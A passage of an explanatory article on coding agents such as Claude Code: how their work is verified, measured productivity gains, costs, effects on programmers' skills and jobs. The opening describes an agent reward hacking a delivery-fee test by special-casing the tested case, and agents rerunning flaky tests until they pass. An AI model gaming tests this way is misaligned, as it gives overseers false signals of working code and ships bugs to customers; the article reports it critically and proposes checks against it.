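The test passes, but a customer with a $56 order and the same coupon still gets free delivery. A real fix would subtract the coupon before comparing the total with 5000. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the agent earns its reward, a passed test, without doing the work the test was supposed to measure.

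Even without any dishonesty, an agent's tests can miss errors in its code. If the agent treats prices as dollars when they are in cents, it will probably make the same mistake in both the program and the test, and the test will pass.

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of test that faulty code is less likely to pass. One is the end-to-end test, which uses the running program as a customer would, by putting something in the cart, paying and waiting for the confirmation page. It fails if the payment form doesn't load, even when each part of the checkout passes its own test. It would have caught the forgotten $5 if it had also opened the invoice.

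A property test checks a rule that must always hold by generating thousands of inputs to try to break it. Someone still has to choose the right rule, which for the shop could be that any order under $50 after the coupon pays $5 for delivery. The function above would fail almost immediately, because an agent can't write a special case for every order.

A differential test runs an old and a new version of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, so it is useful for rewrites like Bun's. It doesn't help with a new feature, which has no old version to compare with.

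Osmani also recommends having a separate agent check the work. In Anthropic's tests on generating structured files, a grader that compared Claude's work with a written list of requirements raised the success rate by up to ten percentage points. Unreliable tests make checking less effective. If a test often fails for no reason, agents learn to rerun it until it passes, and they will do the same when the failure is real.

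Even rare cheating would add up at Anthropic's volume. If one change in a thousand contained a cheat, 30 of the 30,000 changes that land in its main codebase each day would contain one. Reviewers have to look for these cheats deliberately, because code with a cheat like the one in the delivery function still passes its test.

A programmer who runs loops like Cherny's can apply the same remedies in a few lines of a prompt. For the shop, one agent would be responsible for everything that affects what customers pay. It would have to check each change against a written list of rules, such as the one for coupons, and report any problem to a person, even if another agent had already approved the code.

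## How much more do programmers get done this way?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic, which published the figure, warned that it was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

The company's other figures are lower. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Cherny told Lenny's Podcast in February that productivity per engineer had increased 200%, meaning it had tripled, according to the transcript on Versolexis. WorkOS, which sponsored a later event with Cherny, defines the same 200% as the rise in merges per engineer per day since Anthropic adopted Claude Code.

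Lines of code have risen more than merges, so the average merge has probably grown. A bigger merge may contain more work, or the same work in more lines.

Some press reports give the eightfold figure the wrong baseline and, more seriously, call it productivity. Lichtenberg, for example, compares it with a "2021-2025 baseline" and calls it a "productivity jump". Those dates come from the introduction to Anthropic's article, but the body compares with 2024 and explains that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Output was already climbing in 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If 2025 as a whole averaged 1.75 times the old level, a 2021–2025 baseline would be 15% higher than the 2024 level, and the increase would be about sevenfold.

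Anthropic also writes that the "typical engineer" merged eight times as much, but the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. A few people who run hundreds of agents could raise that average well above what most of their colleagues merge.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude took the whole month, that is a 48-fold speedup.

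But Anthropic would never have given an engineer four years to do this, and it lists the fixes among the work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. It gained a more reliable API, which may be worth much more or much less than four years of an engineer's time.

METR (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of gain when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the dashboard wasn't very important to the project.

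Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such estimates are, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

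Anthropic avoided part of this problem by polling people about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The result still depends on their guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

### If only the typing gets faster

Cherny told Platformer that typing code used to take maybe half his day. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up:

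S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, s is how many times faster that part has become, and S is how many times faster the whole job is. For Cherny, p is 0.5. If an agent produced his code eight times as fast, S would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. If the code took no time at all, p/s would be zero and S would be 2, so his output could at most double, however many agents he ran, as long as nothing else changed.

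To gain more than that, he also has to spend less time on the other half. Suppose he used to work eight hours a day, four of them typing, and typing now takes no time.

| Overall gain | Time for what used to take a day | What the other four hours must shrink to |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 hours | 4 hours, no change |
| 3× | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 4× | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8× | 1 hour | 1 hour |

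The threefold and fourfold gains are plausible on this arithmetic. The other half of his day included debugging and working out how things behave, and an agent can do a lot of both. Conversations with users are harder to shorten. If they still take one of those four hours, his gain can't exceed eightfold, even if everything else takes no time.

The formula also leaves out new work. If he now spends an hour checking the agents' code instead of four hours typing his own, the work that used to fill his day takes five hours and the gain falls to 1.6 times.

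Cherny said in Aspen that the bottleneck at Anthropic had moved from writing code to reviewing it, and then to maintaining and securing it. His advice was to find the bottleneck and solve it.

Deciding what to build may be harder to hand over to AI than writing code. Anthropic reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and more coding agents don't help with that. Cherny has hundreds of Claude instances reading users' comments and bug reports for product ideas. WorkOS reports that in June he considered most of those ideas bad, but expected most later ones to be good within months.

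### What eight times the code is worth

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before. Since coding was only half the job, they could have merged at most twice as much if each feature still needed the same planning and discussion. Either planning and discussion have sped up too, or engineers now produce much more code for each hour they spend on them.

Kwa assumes the second and asks how much extra research the additional code is worth, using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas. The formula raises the amount of code to the power of coding's share of working time, does the same for the other work, and multiplies the two. If coding was half the job and the amount of other work hasn't changed, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output.

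The gain can exceed the twofold limit because code can partly replace other work. The online shop's team might once have spent a week arguing about which of three checkout pages customers would prefer. Now an agent can build all three, and the team can test them on customers.

Kwa's answer hardly changes under different assumptions about how easily code replaces other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up simple code much more than critical code, and it falls further if AI makes code wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the data were too sparse to show much more than an increase. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines do the work of only 4.4 times as many, and the gain is about twofold.

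Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between the tasks in a project, and none of them would have written it by hand. But Kwa counts improvement only in coding. If AI made the other half of the work just 1.3 times as productive, the 2.8 would become 3.2.

Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 times and says others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that coding takes up half of working time, a guess based on what people Kwa asked found reasonable. Still, the calculation is a better guide to Anthropic's gain than the eightfold figure, and its result is fairly close to Cherny's threefold.

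### METR's trials

None of these figures comes from an experiment. METR ran the best-known experiment in the first half of 2025. According to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

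They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the trial ended months before Cherny stopped writing code by hand and its main tools were much weaker than the ones he uses. But the developers misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is still a reason to distrust self-estimates, including the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. People may have become better at judging since then, but METR hasn't been able to repeat the comparison cleanly.

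In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 developers from the first and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable.

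The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. An agent cuts five of them from ten hours each to two, and the other five take two hours each with or without it. With AI, the whole list takes 20 hours instead of 60. But if the developer submits only the five short tasks, the trial finds no gain because it leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up.

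The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR (2026) mentions one participant who didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. Hours per task would mean very little for someone like Cherny, who has hundreds of agents.

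Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. So the 19% slowdown may have been too pessimistic an estimate, even for the tools of early 2025.

METR (2026) also used records of Claude Code sessions to estimate the time saved by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It estimated that the tasks they did with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people give Claude the tasks it is good at and some of those tasks matter little.

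In Aspen, Cherny recommended that companies run "shootouts", in which one team gets Claude Code, another doesn't, and the company compares their speed, security and polish. The design is sensible, but a company that tried it now would probably have the same problem METR had, because the second team might use agents anyway, or its best engineers might ask to move to the first.

### More code than finished software

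Studies of whole companies avoid the refusals by observing what people do anyway, but they can't rule out that people who choose AI differ from those who don't. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's similar Copilot CLI in January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the records of colleagues who used neither. The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain hadn't clearly faded by the end of April.

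Engineers merged more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on more days. Compared with their own weeks without an agent, they merged 15% more when they used one on three days and 50% more when they used one on five or more. But engineers may both use agents more and merge more pull requests in weeks when they have a lot of simple coding to do, so the agents may not have caused all of the difference.

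The gain was 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot. Engineers also weren't assigned to the tools at random, so this is weak evidence about which one is better.

All these engineers already had AI completion and chat in their editors, so the 24% is only the gain from adding an agent to those tools.

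Developers who adopt AI tools increase their pull requests more than their releases of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Some had adopted all three kinds of tool studied, which were code completion, agents that run on the developer's own computer and agents that run remotely. These developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

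Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They also looked at four app stores. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the stores. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in records of engineers' work at 718 companies up to March 2026. After a company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks they finished and put into use didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

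The studies and Anthropic's own figures line up like this:

| Source | Lines of code | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average engineer | 8× | 3× (merges) | No figure |
| Demirer and colleagues, users of all three kinds of tool | 17.3× | 2.5× | 1.3× (releases) |
| Chen and Stratton, whole companies | 1.3× | 1.2× | At most 1.12× (tasks) |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, Microsoft adopters | Not measured | 1.2× (merged) | Not measured |

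Chen and Stratton's numbers are lower partly because they include engineers who had access to an agent but rarely used it. Demirer and colleagues cover only public projects, where many people work alone and nobody has to approve their code. But in both studies the gain is smaller for finished work than for earlier stages. If it shrinks as much at Anthropic, Cherny's threefold rise in merges overstates how much more work the company finishes.

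CircleCI, which runs continuous integration (CI) for thousands of teams, has seen the same pattern at the point where code is merged. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that CI activity rose 59% across 28 million runs, while activity on the median team's main branch, which holds the merged code, fell 7%.

One recent randomized trial tested Claude Code itself, though with social scientists rather than programmers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026) reports that after six months, the 400 social scientists randomly given access had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so some of those projects may still lead to one.

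Cherny explains weak results like these by comparing AI with the office computers of the 1980s and 1990s. He cites a 1990 magazine article about companies that had bought them. Those companies became more productive if they threw out their filing cabinets, but not if they put a computer in the corner and carried on as before. He says Anthropic has organized all its work around Claude.

The comparison is reasonable, because most of the companies in these studies had used agents for a few months at most and still reviewed code much as before. The data also stop in spring 2026, before several stronger models came out. But that other companies will catch up is a prediction, and a programmer who just installs Claude Code won't get a gain that depends on reorganizing the company.

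A two- to threefold gain is believable for Anthropic's engineers for now, and Cherny may be well above their average. Most programmers elsewhere probably gain much less from an agent than you would expect from the amount of new code.

### What a fleet of agents costs

Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a *Fortune* report that gives $5 per million tokens as the lowest rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. According to the same report, employees at Meta used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the heaviest user used 281 billion. At $5 per million, that person's tokens would have cost $1.4 million and the company's $300 million. Meta may have paid much less, because large customers can negotiate discounts.

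An agent's cost is hard to estimate from token prices, because one agent may read far more than another. In a research project at Anthropic, agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, which gives a rough rate of $22.50 an hour per agent. At that rate, the cost of a fleet like Cherny's depends almost entirely on how long each agent runs.

| What runs each day | Agent-hours | Cost per day |
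|---|---|---|
| 2,304 subagents for two minutes each | 77 | $1,700 |
| 300 agents for eight hours each | 2,400 | $54,000 |
| 3,000 agents for eight hours each overnight | 24,000 | $540,000 |

The first row, the example of two dozen half-hourly loops each starting two subagents per run, comes to about $630,000 a year. The last row would cost nearly $200 million a year for one engineer, so most of the "few thousand" agents that Cherny runs overnight must finish quickly or do very little. His employer also sells the tokens, so it pays only what they cost to produce.

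Cherny compares such bills with the cost of an engineer. He advises founders to put fewer people on a project than they think it needs and to give those people plenty of tokens.

Suppose an engineer costs a company $300,000 a year in pay and benefits. The $630,000 fleet costs slightly more than two engineers, so the person running it has to do the work of about three to justify it. That is possible if Cherny's threefold figure measures finished work, but the gains at most companies have been too small. At Microsoft, 24% more pull requests would be worth at most $72,000 a year per engineer, if the extra requests are as useful as the rest. If finished work rises by 12%, the most that Chen and Stratton's data allow, the gain would be worth at most $36,000 a year.

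His main example is the rewrite of Bun, which used about $165,000 of tokens at public prices. Three engineers for a year would have cost $900,000 on the same assumption, more than five times as much. Even counting Jarred Sumner's time and his team's later repairs, the rewrite was probably much cheaper than one done by hand.

But Sumner would never have set aside a year for the rewrite, so Anthropic spent $165,000 on something it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving $900,000. An engineer's pay is the right comparison for work that a company would have paid an engineer to do. A rewrite like this one, or the 800 API fixes, should be judged by whether the result is worth the price of the tokens.

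## What happens to programmers' skills and jobs?

In late May, when Cherny had gone more than six months without writing code, Platformer asked him whether he could feel his skills fading. He said that it was "not about atrophy at all", because programming has always changed. His grandfather programmed with punch cards in the Soviet Union about 70 years ago. Later programmers wrote machine code, then assembly language, and then languages such as Java and Python. Now they talk to an agent. Soon, he thinks, they will talk to an agent that talks to the agents that write the code.

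### Is an agent like a compiler?

Cherny is right that programmers have given up skills before without much harm. Few of them could write a large program in assembly today, because compilers translate their code for them. In Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), an engineer makes the same comparison but adds that, as a result, most programmers no longer have a deep understanding of how a program uses memory. That knowledge still matters in some software, as Bun's many memory bugs showed.

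But a compiler follows fixed rules. The programming language's definition specifies what each line must do, so a programmer can work out a program's behavior from the source code and rarely has to read the translation. An agent has to guess what the user meant. "Make delivery free on orders of $50 or more" leaves open whether the $50 is before or after a coupon, and whether the offer applies abroad. The same agent could choose differently on different days. A compiler has no such choices to make when it translates `total >= 5000`.

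A more predictable model wouldn't remove this difference. Even if an agent always gave the same answer to the same request, it would still have to fill in whatever the request left out.

A team that compiles a program keeps the source code and can discard the compiled version, because compiling again will reproduce it. An agent might build something else on a second run, so a team that uses one keeps the code and often discards the conversation. The code is still the only exact record of what the program does, so somebody has to be able to read it or trust another model to read it.

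Working with an agent is more like giving the job to another programmer than like using a compiler. Cherny seems to accept that it takes some experimenting. At the Computer History Museum in September, the interviewer brought up computer scientist Butler Lampson's suggestion that computing might become more like biology, and Ko reports that Cherny agreed. Biologists learn what an organism does by observing it, which programmers seldom have to do with a compiler.

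### What people learn when AI writes the code

Cherny had been programming for many years when he stopped writing code by hand. Someone who is still learning may never acquire the skill, and several experiments have tested this.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. A random half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The others worked without AI. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

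Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the AI users scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The paper puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into and fixed more errors. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior. AI users scored lower at every level of experience.

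Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
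| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So half of the AI users apparently learned as much as people who worked without it, including some who let the assistant write code. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

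The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, already an old model by then. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because users spend less time working out what to ask. They also had trouble keeping participants from using AI, much as METR did in its productivity trials. In an early version of the study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did. In the next version, after an explicit warning, about a quarter still did.

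In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general examples of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained or what a particular piece of code was for.

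The students then added new features without the agent. Those who had used it did about as well as the others, because they started with a better program. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that first program, the former agent users did worse. With an agent, weak students also handed in first programs as accurate as those of strong students, so a teacher or employer who looked only at the finished game couldn't have told them apart.

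Results from outside programming are more mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such trials, those gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations. The overview also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI made people worse at working alone afterwards, especially if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

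How AI affects programmers' skills may depend on their ability as well as their habits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of letting AI replace practice tended to improve more slowly, but this wasn't true of those who had qualified for the top international competitions.

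### Can someone who has stopped writing code still judge it?

Nobody has run an experiment on programmers who, like Cherny, were already experts when they stopped writing code by hand. In Balepur's study, students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood the agent's code better. Cherny wrote a book on TypeScript, so he should be able to spot a bad TypeScript function for years to come.

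But reading code seems to be a poor substitute for writing it. Students who approved the agent's edits one file at a time got 78% of the questions about their program right, compared with 62% for those who approved nothing. Even the first group scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves. Cherny often has only a few minutes for each pull request, so he can't be getting much practice from reading either.

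It also depends on what he has to judge. Andrej Karpathy's agent matched payments to accounts by email address, and to see why that was wrong, he only had to know that people often have more than one address. One of the bugs in the Rust version of Bun came from a line that the compiler removes from the released program. A reviewer would have to know Rust well to notice that. Such detailed knowledge of a language probably fades sooner, and Cherny may never acquire it for any language or library he first uses through an agent.

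Anthropic's staff worried about losing their coding skills before Cherny stopped writing code. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One engineer admitted to "for sure atrophying" but said the skills could come back if needed. A senior engineer felt safe, having learned to program "the hard way", but thought a beginner would now have to make a deliberate effort to improve. Some staff solved certain problems by hand to keep in practice. Cherny mentions one colleague who still writes C++ at weekends for fun.

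His impression that nothing is fading isn't strong evidence. A programmer who never tries to write code by hand has few chances to notice if it has become harder, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about their own speed. In February, according to Munis, Cherny said that engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". That will be true only if AI reviewers become good enough to catch the mistakes that experienced people catch now. If they don't, companies will still need people who can judge code but will have trained fewer of them.

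### Asking Claude instead of a colleague

Beginners have traditionally learned much of the job from the people around them. In Aspen, an audience member asked Cherny what a company loses when new engineers no longer need colleagues to get unstuck. According to Lichtenberg, he said new members of his team had told him they talk to Claude so much that "they don't get a chance to meet the team as much". The company now encourages engineers to program in pairs with each other as well as with Claude, and his team socializes a lot. Cherny's reason is that the team often guesses wrong, and people have to feel safe doing so.

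Anthropic is partly responsible for employees taking questions to Claude instead of colleagues. Cherny told Platformer that newcomers are told to ask Claude almost any question they have, from how to contribute code to how to claim an expense. In the 2025 survey, one employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said teamwork hadn't changed. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, but conceded they got better answers and learned faster.

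Claude can answer from the code and from whatever the company has written down. If a new engineer at the online shop asks why the invoice file has its own delivery rule, Claude can find the date of the change and its description. A colleague might remember that the accountants insisted on the rule after an argument, and suggest asking them before changing it.

### What Cherny predicts about jobs

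In February 2026, on Lenny's Podcast, Cherny predicted that by the end of the year everyone would code and also do the work of a product manager, the person who decides what a product should do. He said "builder" would start to replace the title "software engineer", and that the change would be "painful for a lot of people".

He had seen this happen on his own team. The engineers' manager, who hadn't coded in 15 years, now writes software with Claude, and so do the product manager, the designer and someone from finance. He also points to a hackathon, a contest to build something quickly, that Anthropic held for its model Opus 4.7. Most of the winners, including an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter, weren't professional engineers. These examples show that people in other jobs can now make working software, but winning a contest doesn't mean they could maintain a program that thousands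 of people rely on.

By May, Cherny was predicting that a lot of companies would need fewer engineers, because each engineer gets more done, while a lot of others would need many more, because they could now attempt more.

The number of programming jobs could fall or rise, depending on how much more software people want once it is cheaper. Cherny offered no estimate of that. Suppose engineers get 2.5 times as much done, the central estimate that the METR researcher Thomas Kwa gave for Anthropic. A company that wants twice as much software as before then needs 20% fewer engineers, while one that wants four times as much needs 60% more.

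Cherny predicted that in three years there would be 100 times more people "writing code or using agents to write code", though nobody would call them engineers. In Aspen he estimated that 50 million people could code in the past. A hundred times that is five billion, or about 60% of the world's population. The prediction is conceivable only if it counts people who ask a phone app for a small tool without knowing that it writes a program to make one.

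Cherny tells new computer science graduates that entry-level jobs still exist, but that anyone at all entrepreneurial should start a company. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, was gloomier in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

### The printing press

Cherny often compares coding agents to the printing press. In his account, about 10% of Europeans could read before Gutenberg, and professional scribes did the reading and writing. Printing then made books 100 times cheaper, and within fifty years Europe had produced more literature than in the previous thousand. Literacy spread over the next couple of centuries.

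Historians' estimates support some of this. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, in *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), estimated that western Europe produced about 12.6 million printed books by 1500, against roughly 11 million manuscripts in the thousand years before. Cherny's claim about output is about right if he means copies. His 10% figure is a reasonable guess for a period when nobody measured literacy. But a hundredfold drop in price is far too much for the early decades. Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), estimated that prices fell by about two thirds between 1450 and 1500, or about threefold, and they kept falling after that.

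The comparison also fails on the point Cherny cares about most. Printing spread literacy by giving people a reason to learn to read. An agent lets people get software without learning to code, much as a very cheap scribe would have let a medieval merchant send letters without learning to write.

Cherny cites an interview with a scribe who was glad to have more time for binding and illustrating books, though Munis notes that Cherny didn't identify the document. One scribe's account doesn't show how the others fared, and copying books by hand largely died out as a trade. Cherny acknowledges that printing also led to terrible religious wars. Printing's benefits took a couple of hundred years to arrive, and a similar delay would be too long to help a programmer who loses a job in 2027.

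### The tractor

Cherny uses the tractor to explain why a useful invention can spread slowly. He counts 70 years from John Froelich's tractor, built in Iowa in the 1890s, to the 1960s, and adds that early tractors were expensive and took training to use. According to the US Department of Agriculture's chronology of American farming, tractors first outnumbered horses and mules combined in 1954. That makes it about 60 years, which hardly affects his argument.

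He doesn't mention that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 41% in 1900 to 4% in 1970, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (2005), by Carolyn Dimitri and colleagues. Tractors were only one cause, along with better seeds, fertilizer and higher wages in the cities. Farms produced far more food but needed far fewer workers, because people can eat only so much. Programmers will do better than farmers if demand for software grows much more than demand for food did. It may well, since companies have long lists of software they want but can't afford.

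If AI spreads much faster than the tractor did, as Cherny expects, it will be harder on workers. When farm jobs disappear over seventy years, many farmers can retire and leave their children to find other work. Most of the programmers affected would be in mid-career if their jobs disappeared over seven years.

### Levie and Manyika

Platformer interviewed two executives with calmer views in the same series. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online storage company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human work will be hard to automate. James Manyika, who oversees technology and society at Google, said technology has become better at automating tasks, but not whole jobs.

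Cherny's account of his work supports Manyika so far. Claude took over the typing, which used to be half of his day, and he still has a job. But he expects agents to take over much of the other half too, and some already look through users' complaints and propose new features. Levie may be right that some human work will always remain, but that may not save many jobs. If ten programmers used to build a product and one can now do what agents can't, the other nine have to find other work.

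Manyika also worries that the people who gain most from AI are already well paid. Cherny pointed to the electrician and the carpenter who won prizes at the hackathon, but a few winners are weak evidence of who benefits overall. He also said that companies should give all their employees tokens to experiment with.

### Openings and hiring in late 2026

The market for software engineers has stalled but not collapsed. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses a count of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the year to November 2026. There were fewer engineering openings that November than in March.

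Actual hiring looks worse, but most of the drop since 2022 came too early for coding agents to have caused it. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022. Rachitsky reports that hiring has fallen 17% since January 2024, which implies a rate of about 136,000 a year then. On that rough calculation, four fifths of the fall from the peak happened more than a year before Anthropic released Claude Code.

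Interest rates explain those years better. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back after central banks raised rates in 2022. AI may have prevented a recovery since then, but that would be hard to see in these numbers.

Rachitsky thinks openings have risen while hiring has fallen because good engineers are hard to find. Companies may also be leaving advertisements up for jobs they are in no hurry to fill. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since one is global and the other covers the United States.

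Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in US listings for software developers. But senior and AI-related jobs led that recovery, and employment among young developers fell by 20%.

### The youngest workers

The best evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in the exposed occupations relative to the others. Experienced workers showed no such decline.

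The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* has data through June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. On the same measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025, as 冷眸 (2026) explains in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese article on the study. The earlier figure of 16% is not comparable because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had changed how they measure the gap. The gap therefore widened by about four percentage points in eleven months, during which Cherny and many others stopped writing code by hand.

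The 19% measures how far employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of young workers in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs to AI. If each group had 100 workers before generative AI spread and the less exposed group has since grown to 110, a 19% gap means the exposed group has shrunk to about 89. Companies reduced employment mainly by hiring fewer people, and to a lesser extent through dismissals. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers do their tasks.

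Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they account for interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

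Unemployment figures are less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June, July and August 2026, when new American graduates were looking for work. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change the result.

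Both studies can be right. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one at a bank branch is missing from the payroll count for programmers, but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also covered graduates of every subject, so trouble among programmers might hardly show up in their average. The payroll data are more relevant to young programmers, and they suggest that getting a first job has become harder. AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody can yet say how much.

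### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

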